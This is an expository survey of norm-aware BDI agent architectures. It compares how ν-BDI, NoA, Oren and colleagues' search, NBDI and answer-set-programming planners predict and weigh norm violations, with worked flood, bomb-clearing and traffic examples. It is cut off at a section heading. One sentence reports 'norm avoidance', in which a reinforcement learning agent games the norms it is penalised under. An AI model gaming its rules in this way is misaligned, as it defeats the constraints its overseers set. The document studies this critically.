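Kollingbaum and Norman (2003), in *NoA*, presented an early architecture for agents that reason about obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and applied it to automated business transactions. Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues explain in *Norm Refinement* that every NoA plan comes with a list of its effects. A plan is consistent with the agent's norms if it meets three conditions:

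- no norm forbids the plan itself;
- none of its effects is a forbidden state;
- none of its effects undoes a state that the agent has an obligation to achieve.

In one example, a research institute's agent must analyze data for a company under a contract that forbids it to disclose the data or exceed the budget. It can use a free online service that requires users to publish their data, or a commercial one that costs more than the budget allows, so either choice would break the contract. NoA labels such options as inconsistent but does not remove them. The agent can still decide to break a norm or try to renegotiate a contract.

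Kollingbaum and colleagues map out all the bindings of an action to show which changes to a contract would help. Suppose an agent can move block *a* or *b* from *r* or *s* to *u* or *v*, which makes eight possible moves. A ban on moving *a* covers four of them. If the agent is also obliged to move *a* away from *r*, the ban covers both ways of doing so. Narrowing the ban to moves from *s* would free both, while widening the obligation to any move would leave four lawful ways to meet it. Tufiş and Ganascia based their three levels of consistency on this work.

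NoA compares a plan's effects with the norms the agent holds at the time. In the flood scenario, neither norm is in force when the agent chooses a plan, so every binding would pass this check.

### Simulating the plan

ν-BDI agents simulate a plan before they adopt it. This requires somebody to describe what each action does. For the flood plan, the descriptions are roughly as follows:

| Action | Who moves | Beliefs added | Beliefs removed |
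|---|---|---|---|
| isolate(X) | nobody | X is blocked; area X + 1 is unsafe | none |
| evacuate(X, Y) | everyone in X | they are in Y; X is clear | they are in X |
| deploy(Z, X) | all emergency workers in Z | they are in X; X is secured; area X + 1 is safe | they are in Z; area X + 1 is unsafe |

The second column reflects what Meneguzzi and colleagues call the scope condition. Once the agent has chosen X and Y, an evacuation moves everyone in X. Conditions for using an action at all, such as X being high-risk, normally go in the plan's context condition.

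Testing a condition when the agent chooses a plan doesn't work if an earlier step in the plan has to make that condition true. Deployment requires X to be clear, but X isn't clear when the agent chooses the plan because the evacuation hasn't happened yet. The designer can either assume that the evacuation will succeed or make deployment a sub-goal with its own plan, so that the agent tests the condition when it reaches that sub-goal.

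For each binding, the agent copies its beliefs and goes through the plan one action at a time:

1. It updates the copied beliefs. In symbols, Bel′ = (Bel \ Del) ∪ Add, where Del and Add are the beliefs that the action removes and adds.
2. It compares the action and the new beliefs with the norms that were in force before the action, and records any violation or fulfilment.
3. It brings new norms into force and removes expired ones.

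When the agent reaches a sub-goal in the simulation, it selects one applicable plan and simulates that too. Step 2 uses the norms in force before the action, so an action cannot violate a norm that it activates. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that an agent might not control what activates a norm, so without this simulation it could violate norms unknowingly.

Suppose that John and Mary are in area 1. The agent considers evacuating them to area 2 and sending Lee, an emergency worker, from area 3:

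| Simulated action | New beliefs | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| isolate(1) | area 1 is blocked, area 2 is unsafe | the ban on evacuating into area 2 begins |
| evacuate(1, 2) | John and Mary are in area 2, area 1 is clear | the agent breaks the ban; the duty to send help from area 2, 3 or 4 begins |
| deploy(3, 1) | Lee is in area 1, area 1 is secured, area 2 is safe | the agent fulfils the duty; both norms expire |

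The agent discovers the violation only because it simulates the first step. Meneguzzi and colleagues' first version of ν-BDI, from 2012, would have missed it because that version derived constraints only from norms already in force. The agent attached these constraints to plan steps, such as Y ≠ 2 for an evacuation, and rejected bindings that did not satisfy them.

The 2012 method also had a logical error that affected bans on a range of values. A ban on evacuating into areas 3 to 5 should produce the constraint that Y is below 3 or above 5. The published formula joins the two parts with "and", so no area can satisfy it. The agent would then lose the whole plan, which is the problem ν-BDI was supposed to solve.

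The definitions in the 2015 version include all three steps above, but the simulation algorithm in its appendix leaves out the first, because it lists the changes in belief without applying them. An implementation of the algorithm as printed will also miss the ban on area 2.

### The six bindings

The plan has six bindings for a flood in area 1 when areas 2 to 5 are available and Y is lower than Z. The score is the number of norms fulfilled minus the number violated.

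| People go to (Y) | Help comes from (Z) | Ban on evacuating into area 2 | Duty to send help from area 2, 3 or 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

Only Y = 3, Z = 4 satisfies both norms, and suppressing the whole plan would discard it. Meneguzzi and colleagues get the same scores. (A simpler table earlier in their preprint is less reliable. It swaps the actions of plans P3 and P4, so the plan they recommend contains the forbidden action.)

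These scores assume that there are emergency workers in areas 3, 4 and 5. In the starting beliefs that Meneguzzi and colleagues give, the only emergency worker is Lee, who is in area 3. Deploying from area 4 would therefore move nobody and leave area 1 unsecured. The agent would still rank Y = 3, Z = 4 first, because under the definitions the duty is fulfilled once the agent performs an action with the right name. The only binding that gets help to area 1 is Y = 2, Z = 3, which breaks the ban.

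This problem comes from the plan rather than the norms. The plan requires Y to be lower than Z, which rules out sending help from area 3 unless people go to area 2. If Y and Z only had to be different, the agent could evacuate people to area 4 or 5, send Lee from area 3 and comply with both norms. Predicting violations helps an agent choose among the options its plan allows, but the agent still can't use options that the plan's author ruled out.

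### Ranking the options

More generally, a ν-BDI agent chooses the option with the highest utility:

utility = base utility + (fulfilments × fulfilment weight) − (violations × violation weight)

The base utility is the value of achieving the goal in that way. The flood scores use a base utility of 0 and weights of 1.

Different settings make the agent more or less strict. If the base utility and the fulfilment weight are both zero, any violation makes the total negative, so the agent can stop simulating an option at the first violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues also suggest a less strict rule that discards an option only if its number of violations exceeds a limit. An agent could start with a limit of zero and raise it by one whenever no option qualifies.

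Suppose area 4 becomes high-risk, so the agent can no longer use it. Three bindings remain, and all of them violate something. With a limit of one violation, two of the three qualify:

- Y = 2, Z = 3, which sends people into an unsafe area;
- Y = 3, Z = 5, which sends help from one area too far away.

Most people would choose the second, but the formula gives both the same score because every violation has the same weight. To tell the two apart, an agent needs a separate weight for each norm.

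The formula also allows violations outside emergencies. Meneguzzi and colleagues give the example of rescue vehicles that normally follow rules about altitude or navigation, but may break them to reach a critically ill survivor. This seems right, but an agent might also break a rule for a small gain in base utility, even when it could achieve the same goal lawfully. A limit on violations would prevent that.

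Counting fulfilments creates a different problem. The agent endangers area 2 by isolating area 1, then earns a point for not evacuating anyone into area 2. A better plan that isolated area 1 without endangering its neighbour would score one point less, because the ban on evacuating people into area 2 would never come into force.

Unfinished duties also distort the ranking. A plan that evacuated area 1 to area 3 and sent no help would score 0, the same as sending help from area 5. With the strict settings, sending help would score −1, so sending none would rank higher. This happens because an obligation counts as violated only when it expires, and this one expires when somebody secures the area. Meneguzzi and colleagues leave such duties open because another plan might still fulfil them, but the agent doesn't check whether it has such a plan.

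### Proofs, testing and cost

Meneguzzi and colleagues prove three propositions about ν-BDI:

- The beliefs that an action adds or removes never contain unfilled variables, so the agent always has specific facts to compare with its norms.
- If a sequence of states fulfils an obligation, any longer sequence containing it does so too.
- If a sequence of states violates a prohibition, any longer sequence containing it does so too.

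The second and third results let an agent stop checking a norm once it knows the outcome. The second assumes that an agent needs to fulfil each obligation only once. It would fail for a duty to hold a valid ticket throughout a ride, because a passenger can comply for ten minutes and then break the rule. None of the results shows that the agent predicts accurately or picks a good plan.

The experimental evidence is thin. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that they tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation, and that analysis and testing show that it needs a reasonable amount of computation. But the 2015 preprint gives no running times or other measurements, and leaves a detailed analysis of the computation needed for future work. The researchers report little about their own evaluation, although they criticise NoA for having none.

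A rough calculation suggests that the amount of computation depends mainly on how many variables a plan has. With 100 areas, the flood plan has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 bindings. If 50 norms are in force, checking three actions per binding takes about 740,000 comparisons, which is easy for a computer. Adding a third area to the plan, again in ascending order, would raise this to 161,700 bindings and about 24 million comparisons. Agents can save some work by simulating shared steps only once, as Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest. For example, all the bindings for a flood in area 1 start with the same isolation step.

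### When the prediction is wrong

The simulation assumes that every action succeeds. Meneguzzi and colleagues justify this by noting that existing BDI architectures have no probabilistic model of failure, and they suggest adding one in future. Without one, an agent can overestimate its compliance. If Mary refuses to leave the flood, area 1 isn't clear, and the duty to send help never begins. The agent has then counted itself as fulfilling a duty it doesn't have.

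A sub-goal with no applicable plan is even worse. The definitions treat it as a step that does nothing, so the simulation continues, and a plan that is bound to fail can appear to break no norms.

White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017) studied how agents can anticipate plan failures, though not norm violations. They gave BDI agents knowledge of their own capabilities, so that the agents could spot threats to a plan and change it before it failed. In an environment with random outcomes, these agents achieved more of their goals than similar agents that only reacted to failures, and the advantage grew as failures with harmful effects became more likely. An agent could watch for likely norm violations in a similar way.

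Other agents can also make a prediction wrong. If the agent chooses Y = 3, Z = 4 and another team then isolates area 2, area 3 becomes unsafe, and evacuating people there breaks the ban. A ν-BDI agent updates its norms in every cycle but considers compliance only when it selects a plan, so it would continue the evacuation and record a violation. Interference between the agent's own intentions can also make a prediction wrong, because the simulation assumes that plans run one at a time.

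The agent could catch many of these cases by checking each step again just before performing it. The constraints in the 2012 version allow this, although Meneguzzi and colleagues preferred to check the whole plan first because abandoning a plan halfway is inefficient. Abandoning an evacuation can also trap people, so the agent needs both checks, and a recovery plan for when a step fails the second check.

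### Forbidden states

A forbidden action is fairly easy to find because its name appears in the plan. A forbidden state is harder because any action could cause it, whatever its name, or several actions could cause it together. For instance, boarding a train puts a passenger on the train without a ticket only if they haven't bought one.

BDI platforms can't look ahead to see whether a course of action would bring about a prohibited state, so Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead. For example, "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "do not board the train without a ticket". They acknowledge that the two rules are not equivalent, but say that this substitution often works. One exception is a passenger who boards with a valid ticket and stays on past the last stop it covers, which breaks the original rule but not the substitute.

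ν-BDI can check for forbidden states because it simulates the agent's beliefs. However, its definitions and its algorithm disagree about a state that already exists when the ban begins. Suppose a norm forbids having anyone in an unsafe area. Susan is already in area 2 when the agent isolates area 1 and thereby makes area 2 unsafe. None of the later steps moves her.

Under the definitions, the agent has one action to end a forbidden state, so all six bindings violate the norm. The algorithm checks only newly added beliefs, so it finds a violation only if the agent sends more people into area 2. Both readings are reasonable, as a norm could require the agent to rescue Susan or merely not to put anyone else in danger, but the designer has to decide which one to implement. Either way, the agent can check only what it believes, so it won't detect the violation if it doesn't know where Susan is.

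A simulation can also end too soon. For example, a rescue vehicle that must not run out of fuel might reach a remote village at the end of its plan with too little fuel to get to a filling station. It has not yet violated the norm, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The designer could make the agent simulate the return trip as well. Forbidding the fuel level from falling below a safe reserve is simpler, but rules out some harmless trips.

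### Summarising effects in the goal-plan tree

A ν-BDI simulation follows only one plan for each sub-goal, so it may miss a lawful alternative. Simulating every combination of plans would fix this but could take a long time. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that summaries of effects might help with some forbidden states.

De Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017), in *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, show how to compute such summaries automatically from a plan library. For each goal, they distinguish two kinds of effects:

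- Must effects hold at the end of every successful way of achieving the goal.
- Mentioned effects appear somewhere in the plans below the goal, but the agent may not bring them about.

The summaries are meant to help a planner combine goals into larger plans, but they could also be used to check norms. If a forbidden state is a must effect of a goal, every way of achieving the goal violates the norm. If the summary doesn't mention the state, the agent cannot cause it by pursuing the goal. If the summary mentions the state but not as a must effect, the agent has to look further down the tree.

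The goal-plan tree for getting coffee is a good example. Suppose a rule forbids carrying somebody else's staff card, which the kitchen plan may involve:

| Part of the tree | Carrying a colleague's card | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| get coffee | mentioned | check each plan |
| buy coffee at the shop | not mentioned | lawful |
| use the pod machine | not mentioned | lawful |
| use the kitchen | mentioned | check how the agent gets a card |
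| get a card: use its own | not mentioned | lawful |
| get a card: borrow a colleague's | must | violation |

The agent can approve the shop and the pod machine without simulating them, and the kitchen too if it uses its own card. If it borrowed a card for the kitchen plan and returned it before finishing, carrying the card would no longer be a must effect of that plan, but it would still be a mentioned effect. An agent that looks for temporary violations therefore needs both kinds of effect.

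Most earlier methods for computing summaries could not handle variables, which de Silva and colleagues consider essential for any realistic BDI program. With variables, a summary can record that an evacuation puts people in area Y, and once the agent has chosen a value for Y, it can check whether that area is on the list of unsafe areas. Even weak summaries can be useful. De Silva and colleagues report that an earlier planner that used only mentioned effects backtracked much less and found plans faster.

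However, summaries list effects separately, so they can show that a plan puts the agent on a train but not that the agent will lack a ticket at that moment. They also omit states that exist beforehand, such as Susan being in area 2. The method of de Silva and colleagues does not allow a goal to appear among its own sub-goals, so it excludes a common way of writing loops, in which a robot moves one square and then adopts the same goal again.

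Both summaries and simulations require somebody to describe the effects of every action, which Winikoff and colleagues call a significant extra burden. They considered using such descriptions to find automatically where norms affect an agent's plans, but were not sure the benefit would justify the work. The work is probably easier to justify for flood response, where there are only a few actions and a mistake could send people into danger, than for an agent that mostly needs to remember to buy a ticket.

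## Weighing the cost of violation against the goal

Some agents have a separate value for each norm, whereas ν-BDI gives every violation the same weight. These agents can use the values to decide which norm to break and whether a goal is worth breaking a norm for. Such decisions become more common once agents recognise the norms that apply to them. In tests of embodied agents, *NormAct* (2026) found that more explicit reminders of a norm cut overall failures from 80% to 49%, while failures to reconcile the norm with the goal rose from 7% to 22%.

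### Choosing actions and norms together

Oren and colleagues represent a plan as an AND/OR tree. The agent must carry out every branch below an AND node, but only one below an OR node. The refugee-camp plan is an AND node with four parts. One of them, clearing the site, is an OR node because the agent can do the work itself or outsource it.

The agent searches this tree for the most valuable way to carry out the plan. For each partial plan, it records the actions so far, their total utility, the norms in force and the constraints on variables such as X and Y. It then repeats these steps:

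1. Take the partial plan with the highest utility so far.
2. List the norms that apply to its next action.
3. For every subset of those norms, add the constraints needed to obey that subset. Discard the subset if no values of the variables satisfy them all.
4. Add the gains for the norms in the subset and subtract the losses for the others.
5. Work out which norms the action switches on or off, and extend the partial plan with each action that could come next.

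Suppose the agent is about to clear a site itself. One norm requires X to be at most 8 and Y to be 2. A second norm, invented for this example, forbids clearing a riverbank where X is below 10. Obeying the first norm gains 4 and breaking it loses 4. Obeying the second gains 1 and breaking it loses 6.

| Norms the agent obeys | Constraint | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| both | X ≤ 8 and X ≥ 10 | impossible |
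| the first only | X ≤ 8, Y = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| the second only | X ≥ 10 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| neither | none | −4 − 6 = −10 |

Obeying the first norm looks best, but the agent also has to build the camp on the same site. A third norm might require the camp to be where X is at least 10, with a gain of 5 for obeying it and a loss of 5 for violating it. The first choice would then total −7 and the second +2, so the agent has to compare whole plans.

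The agent can obey or ignore each norm, so *n* applicable norms give up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> choices per action. With five norms for each of the camp plan's four actions, there are 32<sup>4</sup>, or about a million, combinations for each way of clearing the site. Conflicts between norms rule out some of these.

On the other hand, the agent never has to try individual values of X and Y, because it can treat "X is at least 10" as one option, however large the map is. ν-BDI checks each binding separately, so it slows down on a large map, but it handles many norms better. Oren and colleagues' method therefore suits plans with many possible values and few norms.

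The printed algorithm handles permissions incorrectly. It joins a permission to all the existing constraints with "or", when it should loosen only the norm to which the permission is an exception. Suppose the agent has scouted the site at (20, 5) and has permission to clear land where X is below 40. The combined constraint becomes "X is 20 and Y is 5, or X is below 40", so the agent could clear a site it never scouted.

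### The bomb-clearing test

Oren and colleagues programmed the method in SWI-Prolog, a logic programming language, and tested it on the bomb-clearing grid with these values:

| Event | Utility |
|---|---|
| blowing up a bomb | +10 |
| picking up a bomb | +5 |
| moving onto a dangerous bomb | −1 |
| causing an explosion within one square of the agent | −100 |

When encircled, the weighing agent therefore earns 9 by breaking a norm, while the norm-compliant agent stays put and earns 0. Oren and colleagues give no figures for the weighing agent's small advantage across randomly generated worlds.

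Both agents took about 13 seconds to select an action on a 2.4 GHz computer. The compliant agent considers only one set of norms per action, the full set, so the 2<sup>*n*</sup> choices can't have taken up most of that time. Few norms probably apply to any one action in such a small world. Most of the time presumably went into checking the ways to carry out the plan, which include five possible moves and ten possible final actions.

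The test gives little idea of how often such deadlocks happen elsewhere, or how slow the search becomes when many norms apply at once.

### Stopping at the first complete plan

Oren and colleagues say that their search finds the optimal plan. As printed, however, it stops as soon as the partial plan with the highest utility is complete. This guarantees an optimal plan only if later steps can never add utility, because then every unfinished plan already has equal or lower utility and can't surpass the complete one.

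In the bomb-clearing world, later steps can add 10 to a plan's utility. After scanning, the encircled agent has two kinds of partial plan: staying put, with a utility of 0, and stepping onto a dangerous bomb, with a utility of −1. The search extends the first kind to a complete plan of staying put and doing nothing, which also scores 0. Since no other plan scores higher at that point, the search stops before reaching the plan that steps onto the bomb and ends with a score of 9.

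The printed algorithm would therefore leave the agent stuck in the case Oren and colleagues use to show its advantage. Since their agent did escape, the program they tested probably didn't stop early. They also attribute the 13 seconds to the system evaluating all possible executions of the plan, which fits a search without the early stop.

Removing the stop would make the search optimal but slow. It would also let the search improve on its first answer over time, as Oren and colleagues claim it does. The printed version needs another small correction because it loses the best plan found so far whenever it moves on to a different first action.

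A faster solution is to add an optimistic estimate of what each partial plan could still gain. Oren and colleagues suggest such estimates to speed up the search, for instance by assuming that the agent will break no more norms. In the encircled case, an agent could assume that any unfinished plan will earn another 10:

| Plan | Utility so far | Possible further gain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
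| stay put, then undecided | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| step onto a bomb, then undecided | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| stay put, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stay put, blow up an adjacent bomb | −90 | 0 | −90 |
| step onto a bomb, blow up the one opposite | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The search first extends the plan of staying put and finds only complete plans worth 0 and −90. It then extends the plan of stepping onto a bomb, finds the plan worth 9, and stops. Stopping there is safe only if the estimate is never too low. Some of the other estimates that Oren and colleagues suggest, such as sampling random ways to finish the plan, don't guarantee this.

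They do recognise a similar problem with discarding low-scoring partial plans, which can lose good solutions unless utility only rises or only falls. The same condition applies to stopping early.

### Weighing each norm separately

An agent can avoid the 2<sup>*n*</sup> choices by evaluating one norm at a time. In *NBDI*, Neto, da Silva and de Lucena describe an agent that adds up how far obeying a norm would help or hinder its desires, does the same for breaking it, and chooses the option with the higher total. For 20 norms, the agent computes 40 totals.

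In their example, a rescue agent has to evacuate aid workers in bad weather. One norm obliges it to evacuate them, a second forbids evacuating anyone in such weather, and a third forbids using helicopters. Every reward, punishment or effect on a desire counts as 1.

| Norm | Obey | Break |
|---|---|---|
| evacuate the workers | +3 | −1 |
| no evacuation in bad weather | −1 | −2 |
| no helicopters in bad weather | +1 | −1 |

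The agent prefers to obey all three, but the first two conflict. Obeying the first and breaking the second scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the reverse scores −1 − 1 = −2. The agent therefore evacuates the workers without using helicopters.

With every element set to 1, handing back some troops as a punishment matters as much as leaving people in danger. The printed algorithm is even less sensible, because it never counts a duty imposed as a punishment as a disadvantage. An agent that followed it would ignore every fine, since a fine is a duty to pay.

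Evaluating norms separately also misses how they interact through a plan. If the agent can't reach the workers without helicopters, it can't obey both the first norm and the third. Neto and colleagues' conflict check wouldn't detect this because it looks only for pairs of norms that require and forbid the same state. Oren and colleagues' search could find such a conflict if the plan and its constraints described it.

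### Penalties in a logic program

The agent in Tummala and Inclezan's *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) builds a plan and weighs its violations at the same time, so it needs no plan library. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem with facts, rules and constraints, and a program called a solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit the description. Here, each set contains a plan.

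Oren and colleagues' agent does not always comply with norms, so Tummala and Inclezan are wrong to group it with the always-compliant earlier agents they contrast with their own. It differs from their agents in that it starts from an existing plan.

Their norms come in a policy language that Gelfond and Lobo introduced in 2008, to which they add penalties. The duty to stop for pedestrians at location L looks like this:

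`r6(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)`

`penalty(r6(L), 3)`

This is a strict rule, which means it applies whenever its condition holds. A default rule, which the language marks with the word "normally", can have exceptions. A strict rule always overrides a default rule that contradicts it, and the policy's author can give one default rule priority over another. For example, a default rule permits driving through a green light, but the speeding rule has priority over it, so speeding through a green light is still not allowed.

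These distinctions determine which rules apply. The agent can break any applicable rule, strict or default, if it accepts the penalty. A Python translator turns the policy into a logic program, which adds a penalty when the agent does something forbidden or fails to do something required. The program records the rule and time step for each penalty, so a person can see why a plan scored badly.

The policy must be unambiguous. If one default rule permits an act, another forbids it, and neither has priority, the program has two equally valid readings. Tummala and Inclezan leave ambiguous policies for future work.

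### Safe, normal, risky and emergency driving

The framework extends an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan (2023), in *Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, which gives agents three modes:

- A safe agent breaks no rules and prefers plans with a high share of explicitly permitted actions, then shorter plans.
- A normal agent also breaks no rules, but looks for the shortest plan first.
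- A risky agent takes the shortest plan and ignores the rules.

Tummala and Inclezan show what is wrong with the risky mode in a simple traffic example, with 14 locations and these penalties:

| Violation | Points |
|---|---|
| exceeding a limit below 55 mph by more than 5 mph | 1 if under 10 mph over, 2 if 10 to 19, 3 if 20 or more |
| rolling through a stop sign | 2 |
| passing a "Do not enter" sign | 3 |
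| crossing on red | 3 |
| not stopping for pedestrians or a school bus | 3 at first |

A risky agent that wants to get from location 6 to location 1 finds several plans with four steps and treats them as equally good. The points below assume that it commits no other violations:

| Plan | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A: through 5, 4 and 3 | doesn't stop for pedestrians, and may cross on red | 3 or 6 |
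| B: through 8, 7 and 2, ending at 65 mph where the limit is 45 | passes a "Do not enter" sign, speeds | 6 |
| C: the same route, ending at 45 mph | passes a "Do not enter" sign | 3 |

Penalties distinguish plan C from plan B, but not always from plan A. On this scale, failing to stop for people in the road is no worse than entering a closed street.

The new framework replaces the three modes with two. In non-emergency mode, the agent minimises penalty points and uses travel time to break ties. In emergency mode, it minimises travel time and uses points to break ties. Neither mode trades time against points at a fixed rate, whereas Oren and colleagues' single total would. Between plans B and C, an agent in an emergency chooses B because it saves five units of time, and it would do so even if B carried a thousand points.

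In a longer example, the agent drives from location 6 to location 10. In non-emergency mode, it takes a detour, waits for a school bus, and arrives after 67 units of time with no points. In emergency mode, it passes a "Do not enter" sign and speeds on all four roads, arriving after 30 units with 15 points.

The second plan doesn't seem to be the fastest. A road takes 10 units at 45 mph and 5 at any speed above 55 mph, and the agent drives two of the four roads at 45 mph. If it drove all four at 85 mph, it would arrive after 20 units, still with 15 points. The program may limit speeds on some roads in a way that Tummala and Inclezan don't mention.

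They also suggest setting a maximum travel time and minimising points within it. This is closer to how people drive when they have an appointment, but the agent's choices depend more heavily on how many points each violation carries. If the agent could arrive on time either by driving 8 mph too fast on four roads or by running one red light, it would run the light, because that adds 3 points instead of 4.

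### Plan quality and running time

Tummala and Inclezan compared the new framework with the old one in two domains. In the first, an agent moves between nine rooms using keys and a badge, under rules about matters such as fires, contamination and one-way doors. The second is the traffic example. They ran each scenario ten times on a laptop-class processor and report the average time to find a plan:

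| Domain | New framework | Old framework |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 0.15–0.42 s | 2.3–3.4 s |
| Traffic with 6 possible speeds, 10 scenarios | 3.6–5.5 s | 0.6–1.8 s |
| Traffic with 11 possible speeds, 3 scenarios | 12.6–18.6 s | 0.6–1.2 s |

In the rooms, the new framework was about ten times faster than the old one and found plans of the same length. Tummala and Inclezan attribute the speed to its simpler criteria, which don't require calculating the share of explicitly permitted actions.

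The program was slower in traffic because it also had to choose a good speed for every road. Going from six speeds to eight raised the longest average time in the first ten scenarios from 5.5 to 13.6 seconds. Tummala and Inclezan then made the program skip rules about actions that the agent can't yet physically perform, such as stopping at a location it hasn't reached. This cut the times to between 2.6 and 3.4 seconds with six speeds, and to between 4.5 and 6 seconds with eleven. These times may be acceptable for planning a route, but they're too slow for reacting to a pedestrian.

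The extra time does lead to more sensible driving. Agents in the old normal mode sometimes drove at 5 mph where the limit was 25, because only the number of steps mattered. Agents in the new non-emergency mode stay close to the limit. The new framework also penalizes both violations when an action breaks two rules, whereas the old one counts them as a single violation.

In six of the 13 traffic scenarios, the new emergency plans had more steps than the old risky ones, because the new agent stops for pedestrians and school buses. Tummala and Inclezan reasonably count this as an improvement. But they judge quality by what their own framework optimises, such as time and penalties, which the old framework never tried to optimise. They haven't tested whether people would consider the new plans better.

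### Harm to people

A hard constraint, rather than the three-point penalty, makes the new agent stop for pedestrians. In emergency mode, the agent puts saving time ahead of avoiding penalties, and stopping takes two units of time, so no penalty alone could make it stop. Tummala and Inclezan therefore add a constraint that rejects any plan that incurs a high penalty. They raise the penalty for the rules on pedestrians and school buses to 50 only to label it as high.

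Under a hard constraint, the agent has no plan if every option harms someone. Tummala and Inclezan compare such cases to the trolley problem. For these cases, the people in charge can replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise high penalties first. The agent then weighs harm to people only against other harm to people, not against time or ordinary points.

This seems the right structure, but it protects people only from violations that somebody has labelled harmful. In one test, pedestrians are crossing at location 5, and the road leading there has a 25 mph limit. The agent in emergency mode drives up that road at 85 mph and then stops. This counts as obeying the rule about pedestrians because the model doesn't include braking distances. Speeding and running red lights also kill people, but they count as ordinary violations in the model, worth at most 3 points.

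Extending the label to everything that could hurt someone would stop the agent from ever driving, even to take someone to hospital. All driving carries some risk, and the agent would put avoiding even the smallest chance of injury above every other consideration. Tummala and Inclezan avoid this problem because their model has no probabilities. A real vehicle would need a threshold below which it treats a risk as acceptable, and choosing that threshold means trading safety against other goals.

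### When a penalty becomes a fee

Many people would object to the whole approach, arguing that a prohibition with a price is no longer a prohibition. The legal scholar Robert Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction for doing something forbidden. The website Living Economics illustrates the difference with parking and drunk driving. Many drivers regard a parking fine as the price of convenience, but nobody is supposed to treat a drunk-driving fine that way.

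An agent that only adds up utilities can't make this distinction, because a large enough gain outweighs any loss from a violation. The bomb-clearing agent loses 100 for an explosion next to itself and gains 10 per bomb, so it would accept an explosion that cleared 11 bombs.

The economist Steven Landsburg takes the opposite view of speeding in a newspaper column that Liberty Unbound's *Draft Evasion* criticises. He argues that speeding is bad only when the threat to other drivers exceeds the benefit to the speeder, as measured by the fine the speeder would willingly pay. This view has some appeal in the case of an ambulance. But if agents decide by comparing the fine with their own benefit, the fine has to reflect the danger. In the traffic example, the penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, so an agent already driving at 45 mph on a 25 mph road can go up to 85 mph without paying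 any more.

There is some evidence that fines can change how people see a rule. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. They removed it 12 weeks later. The average number of late pick-ups per centre per week changed as follows:

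| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| without the fine | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that before the fine, parents were unsure what would happen if they were late too often, and that the fine led them to conclude that nothing worse would follow. The researchers don't claim that all fines have this effect, and expect that a very large one would have deterred lateness.

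The finding may not generalize. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) presented online survey respondents with a similar situation. They expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but ten centres in one city is also a small sample.

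Neither study can be used to predict how a program will behave, since a program feels no guilt that a fine could displace. The comparison is still useful for designers. The parents had to infer that a fine was the worst that could happen, but an agent whose only information about a violation is a number can't take any other consequence into account. If breaking a promise also makes other people trust the agent less, or a tenth violation leads to a ban, somebody has to include that in the number.

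The effect of penalties is even harder to predict when an agent learns its behaviour by trial and error. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* notes that penalising forbidden actions doesn't guarantee what such an agent learns, and describes "norm avoidance", in which the agent games the norms. A planner like Tummala and Inclezan's can also look for loopholes, but people can read its rules and see which penalties it predicts it will incur.

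### Who sets the numbers

Oren and colleagues chose the values for the bomb-clearing test themselves and don't explain them. Tummala and Inclezan want domain experts and ethicists to set penalties together, and present their three-point scale only as an illustration.

Experts could probably agree that running a red light is worse than driving slightly too fast. They would find it much harder to say how many minor speeding offences equal one red light, but an agent that adds up penalty points needs that number. If the experts use scores of 1, 2 and 3 only to rank severity, the totals have no clear meaning. Designers who don't trust such totals can rank norms without numbers, or give some norms strict priority over others.

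The right penalty also depends on what the framework is used for. Tummala and Inclezan intend it to guide agents in high-stakes situations such as rescues, and to help policymakers improve rules by simulating how people respond to them. A rescue agent's penalties should reflect how much harm a violation does, whether or not anyone notices it. Simulated drivers should respond to the fine they expect, which depends on their chance of getting caught. The framework always applies the full penalty, so it fits the first use better.

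An institution may also choose a sanction purely for its effect on behaviour. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) describe software that adjusts the fine for speeding on a simulated ring road. Each driver speeds if its budget for doing so covers the fine. In one example, 60% of drivers would pay up to 2, 30% up to 3, and the rest nothing. 90% of them have a reason to speed when the fine is 1, and none do when it is 4.

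The software learns from traffic data how obeying the limit affects lap times and the number of halted cars, and revises the fine accordingly. In the simulations, it found good fines faster than methods that ignored this information. But these fines depend on what drivers are willing to pay. If drivers became richer, the institution would have to raise the fine to keep the same effect. A rescue agent that copied the fine into its own calculations would then become more reluctant to speed to an accident, even though speeding would be no more dangerous than before.

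## Scheduling goals and obligations with deadlines

An agent can fail to meet an obligation because it runs out of time, even if none of its plans breaks a rule. Suppose it has agreed to write two reviews by the end of the day. It has a permissible plan for each, but if each review takes six hours, it will finish at least one late. ν-BDI's simulation would not reveal this, because it considers one plan at a time and works out the order of the plan's steps but not how long they take.

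Alechina, Dastani and Logan designed the language N-2APL for this problem in *Programming norm-aware agents*. N-2APL extends the BDI language 2APL with norms, sanctions, deadlines and durations.

### Obligations as goals with deadlines

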